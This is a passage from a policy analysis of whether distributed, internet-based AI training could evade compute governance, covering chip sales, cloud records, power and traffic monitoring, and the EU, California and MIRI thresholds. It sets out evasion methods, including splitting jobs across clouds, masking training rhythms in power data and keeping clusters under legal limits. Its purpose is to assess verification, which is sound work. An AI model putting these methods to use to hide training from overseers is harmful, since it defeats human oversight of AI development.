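A government that wanted to cheat could protect its researchers from most of these measures. It would supply the official information about where they worked, and it could pressure them before interviews. It could also spread them among many universities and companies with legitimate AI projects, so that no single workplace would look like a frontier laboratory.

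Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a state could defeat measures based on people by using a small, carefully vetted group. They propose combining those measures with technical checks, which the state would need more accomplices to evade. Foreign intelligence services could also work without the state's permission, and the promise of asylum might persuade an insider to talk, as Hussein Kamel did after he left Iraq.

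Short-notice inspections might help less than they appear to. The MIRI draft would require a country to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only after the agreement's Executive Council approved the inspection by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could presumably block an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives countries a stronger right to demand inspections, but according to Scher, no country has ever used it.

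Internet-distributed training adds little to this last threat. A state can scatter its researchers and still train the model in one secret data centre, which would be faster and involve fewer outsiders. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for verification.

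## What chips, payments and public records would still reveal

Even if interviews and staff lists missed every member of a scattered team, the team would still need chips, electricity and a way to exchange data. All of these leave traces, and larger training runs leave more.

### How many machines a large run needs

The average Covenant-72B peer, a server with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, trained at about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. In 100 days (8.64 million seconds), one such peer performs about 3.5 × 10²² FLOP. Completing a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in that time therefore takes about 290 peers. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the estimate for Grok 4, takes a little over 14,000 peers, or some 115,000 chips at eight per peer.

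The table extends the calculation to other sizes and longer runs. The power column assumes 14.3 kilowatts for each eight-chip server, the maximum listed in Nvidia's *DGX B200*.

| Total FLOP | Peers for 100 days | Chips | Maximum power | Peers for one year | Peers for 740 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 29 | 230 | 0.4 MW | 8 | 4 |
| 10²⁵ | 290 | 2,300 | 4 MW | 80 | 40 |
| 10²⁶ | 2,900 | 23,000 | 41 MW | 790 | 390 |
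| 5 × 10²⁶ | 14,000 | 115,000 | 200 MW | 4,000 | 2,000 |

These figures leave out the efficiency a run loses as it adds peers, which Epoch AI estimates at a factor of six for 10,000 nodes.

The last column comes from Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a study from MIRI. A very long run is usually a mistake, because a team that starts later with better chips, better methods and more money will overtake it. Rahman estimates the longest worthwhile run as:

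T = 1 / (growth in chip performance per dollar + growth in software efficiency + growth in spending)

At today's rates (1.37-fold, 3-fold and 3.5-fold a year), the natural logarithms add up to 2.67, so T is 0.375 years, or four and a half months. Rahman assumes that a strict agreement would slow the rates to 6%, 50% and 3% a year, which raises T to 740 days, or about two years. Evaders would thus need far fewer machines under an agreement that slowed progress, but they would have to stay hidden for longer.

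Using the chips more efficiently would also reduce the number of peers needed. Lenovo Press lists 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a B200 in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, so Covenant-72B's peers reached about 22% of their theoretical speed. INTELLECT-1's peers reached 36% across three continents, though with a much smaller model. At 36%, the 100-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need 180 peers instead of 290. Newer chips would also help. Nvidia's *DGX B300* lists 1.5 times the B200 system's speed for 4-bit arithmetic, and if training sped up by as much, the run would need about 190 peers instead of 290.

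### Traces that any run would leave

#### Chip sales

Matching Grok 4's training compute in 100 days would take chips equivalent to about 260,000 H100s, or 1.7% of the world stock that Epoch AI estimated in late 2025. Someone would probably notice one buyer acquiring that many. The 2,300 chips needed for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would be much harder to spot, especially if the contributors already owned them, because the run would then cause no new sales.

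Scher and colleagues propose that governments search distributors' sales records for groups of chips. Rahman prefers a register of who owns each chip, combined with a way to check where it is. A trusted server would send the chip a coded question and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the signal goes there and back within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. Rahman rates this combination as highly effective against private groups and moderately effective against states. It would work on both open and secret projects, but today's chips lack the necessary features, and older unregistered chips would remain usable for years.

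#### Cloud customers

A team that rents its chips leaves a customer record. Transformer reports that cloud companies already collect data on how much their customers use the chips and the network. But a team can rent from several companies at once and stay below the reporting threshold at each, which Kryś and colleagues call "compute structuring". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a RAND model of how this could work for BLOOM, an open language model. Its training took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP and could in theory look like 58 separate jobs of 10²² FLOP each. Covenant-72B's training would make 48 such jobs.

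Cloud companies could detect this by comparing their records, but Kryś and colleagues found that work on customer checks was progressing too slowly. A company would also have to recognise which work is training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) develops software that does this from readings the chips already report. The approach suits rented machines because the customer controls only the software and can't easily falsify the readings. Someone who owns the machines could, so the chips would need protection against tampering. Even if a company recognised training on one server, it wouldn't know which other servers belonged to the same run.

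#### Electricity

Frontier data centres are easy to find because of their size and power use. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with around 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect that sites with fewer than 100 would be difficult to find. One Covenant-72B peer has about 18 H100-equivalents. At full power it uses as much electricity as about 11 households, based on Kryś and colleagues' household figures, so it could pass for a small business.

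Power readings are more useful at a site that inspectors already know about. During training, the chips compute and exchange results in a regular rhythm, so their power use rises and falls with it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested software that follows this rhythm even when its speed drifts. On simulated data, it detected at least 96% of training runs that an operator had declared as inference, with a 1% false alarm rate. The meter only had to take two readings per second.

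The researchers also tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only one worked, which was to vary the amount of work enormously from step to step. In its strongest form, this hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the software still caught at least 87% of runs over a full day. In small training experiments, the method also needed 93–267% more compute for the same result.

These results apply to a scattered training run only if its servers are in monitored data centres. A meter at a known site could show that a machine supposedly answering customers' questions was training a model, but it wouldn't help inspectors find a server in an office they didn't know about.

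#### Network traffic

Each Covenant-72B peer downloaded up to 2.6 terabytes a day in regular bursts, an unusual pattern for a home or small office, though the peers' operators had no reason to hide it.

A team that wanted to hide its training run from internet providers could probably do so. Rahman calculates that servers could contribute to a run of more than 10²⁵ FLOP with less than 40 Mbps of traffic each, while the average American home connection has a download speed of 310 Mbps. This presumably involves the network combining updates so that peers don't each download all of them. Encryption hides the contents of the traffic, and the peers could vary its timing without slowing the training. Rahman therefore rates monitoring by internet providers as having very little effect, though more research could change that.

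*Beyond Training* (2026) reports that low-communication methods can make each machine's computing and bandwidth use "indistinguishable from non-AI workloads". That is plausible for bandwidth, but the claim about computing conflicts with the results of Kimpson and colleagues, at least where a monitor can measure the machine directly.

### Traces that depend on the project being open

#### Storage accounts

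Cloudflare presumably has billing details and connection records for the accounts that Covenant-72B's peers used to exchange updates, and these could help investigators identify the account owners. The outside storage services that Psyche and Pluralis-8B used may have similar records.

A secret team would still have to store its files, but it wouldn't publish their location. If it used private servers, investigators would need an informant or a seized machine to find the files.

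#### Payments on public blockchains

Lidin and colleagues counted Covenant-72B's 70 peer IDs using Bittensor's blockchain, and anyone else can do the same. The records don't name the accounts' owners, but if an owner sold tokens at an exchange that checks its customers' identities, investigators could trace the tokens there. Since accounts can change hands, the person who sold the tokens may not have supplied the server.

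Payment records depend more than any other trace on a project being open, because projects use public payments to attract strangers. A closed group could pay its members by bank transfer or use machines it already owned, but large purchases would still show up in ordinary financial records. Rahman estimates that a hidden training run on the scale of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B (3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP) would need about $441 million of hardware, and expects that a private buyer spending that much would be easy to detect.

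### Which legal limits the runs would cross

None of the five projects has trained a model large enough to reach the compute thresholds in current European or Californian law. The European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶, as DLA Piper (2025) points out in a comparison of the two, and requires developers to publish safety information and report incidents. MIRI's draft agreement, which no government has adopted, is much stricter:

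| Rule | Threshold | Covenant-72B's 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft: approval and monitoring | 10²² | 48 times the threshold |
| MIRI draft: ban | 10²⁴ | 48% of the threshold |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | 4.8% |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | 0.48% |

INTELLECT-1, Consilience and Pluralis-8B would also have needed approval under the MIRI draft. Consilience would have broken the ban if Nous Research had completed the planned 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, though that is less than half the EU's threshold.

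If the largest internet-trained runs kept growing 4.8-fold a year, as they did between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, they would reach the EU's threshold in early 2028. At Epoch AI's 20-fold rate, they would reach it in spring 2027.

The draft has a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of models that existed before the agreement. INTELLECT-3 may well have exceeded it. Prime Intellect used 512 H200 chips for two months. Assuming each chip has the H100's peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, running at 4% of that peak would have been enough to exceed the limit. But those two months included preliminary experiments, which might count as separate runs.

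#### One Covenant-72B peer would exceed the cluster limit

The MIRI draft also restricts how many chips anyone can keep outside monitored facilities. The limit is the equivalent of 16 H100 chips in either speed or memory. Eight B200s exceed it on both counts:

| | MIRI limit | Eight B200 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Speed (16-bit) | 15.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | 18 × 10¹⁵ |
| Memory | 1,280 GB | 1,440 GB |

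Each Covenant-72B peer would therefore have had to be in a declared facility, even if it had never joined a training run. Slightly smaller servers would fall below both limits, but joining them together for training would still be illegal, because the draft counts chips as a single cluster if they are "networked to perform workloads together", wherever they are. To enforce this, inspectors would have to discover that the servers were connected.

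Rahman modelled a well-funded developer who tries this with servers that each stay within the speed limit, connections of 100 Mbps and up to 740 days:

| Target FLOP | Servers | Hardware cost | FLOP a well-planned central run would need for the same quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

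To get these results, Rahman multiplies the FLOP that the chips perform by two factors. The first accounts for losses from scattered training, such as those caused by infrequent exchanges and by averaging many copies of the model. This factor is 0.37 in the second row, so the chips have to perform about 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match 10²⁵ FLOP of training in one place. The second factor accounts for the limited memory of each server, which forces the developer to train a smaller model on more text than would be efficient.

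Rahman concludes that scattered training could exceed every current or proposed threshold and match current frontier models. It could plausibly exceed the lower thresholds, but the claim about frontier models doesn't fit the estimates. Even the $3.8 billion network produces a model equivalent to one trained with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 1/24 of Grok 4's compute. The estimates also rest on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, and Rahman acknowledges extrapolating to as many as 250 times that number.

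Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so without the memory limit, a server could hold a large model and stay within a limit based on speed alone. Rahman recommended also counting memory, and the draft's current wording does so. Rahman estimates that this makes an evader use about five times as many servers for the same quality and raises the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run by about half.

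### Who counts as the developer

SB 53 covers anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a model above its threshold, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A core team can initiate a scattered run without owning any of the chips, so Prime Intellect, Nous Research, Covenant AI and Pluralis would each be the obvious developer if its run were large enough. It is less clear whether the people who supplied the servers also "trained" the model.

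The law's additional duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Prime Intellect and Nous Research both earn far less, so either could train a model above the law's compute threshold and have fewer obligations than OpenAI would for the same model.

Teutonic is a harder case, since its organisers started the contest but the miners did the training. Each winner added only a small part of the total, and it may be that no single miner would come near the threshold. A regulator would have to decide whether to add the miners' work together and, if so, whether to hold the organisers responsible for all of it.

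The MIRI draft avoids some of this by making each government responsible for stopping illegal training on its territory. But if a run needs approval, the developer would have to submit the code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors would have to be at the training facility to approve the run. Covenant-72B had no single facility for inspectors to visit, so a similar run would probably have to move into declared data centres, which would defeat much of its purpose.

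Responsibility would be hardest to assign in the fully decentralised network that Kryś and colleagues worry about, and governments might also be unable to shut it down. They could currently stop most powerful models, even those with public parameters, by cutting off the data centres that run them, because few people can afford enough chips to run such models at scale. A network of thousands of independent owners would have no comparable central point to cut off. For now, an authority could still order the organisers of any of the five projects to stop.

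### Whether existing tools are enough

Spreading training across many sites changes where the chips can be, but it doesn't reduce the number a developer needs. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect export controls on chips to remain useful. They think governments may not need to intervene if community-trained models stay far behind the frontier and defences against misuse improve. They also see benefits in pooled training, such as letting hospitals or companies contribute to a model without handing over private data.

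Epoch AI draws a narrower conclusion, that internet training limits which models a rule can control if its enforcement depends on large data centres. Such a rule can control only models too large to train without one. That threshold is currently somewhere above the 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP used to train Covenant-72B, and it will rise as the networks grow.

Heim and Pilz argue that few companies own enough chips for frontier training, which implies that existing tools are enough for now. Governments could watch those companies' chip purchases, according to Transformer, and cloud companies could share information about everyone else. Sceptics answer that AI computing is "just distributed computing", so controlling it would mean controlling nearly all computing, an argument that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* attributes to Mueller. The same review warns that large training runs could become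 hard to detect within a decade if scattered training keeps growing.

Heim and Pilz have the better argument at the frontier, where a team would need to gather over 100,000 chips, but their case is weaker for smaller runs. Transformer's article assumed that scattered sites would need large new fibre-optic cables, which would be easy to spot, but Covenant-72B's peers used ordinary internet connections. To enforce a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP, as MIRI proposes, inspectors would need to be able to find as few as 29 servers of the kind those peers used. If the servers were in 29 different buildings and their owners kept quiet, current chip records, power data and network monitoring would probably not reveal them.
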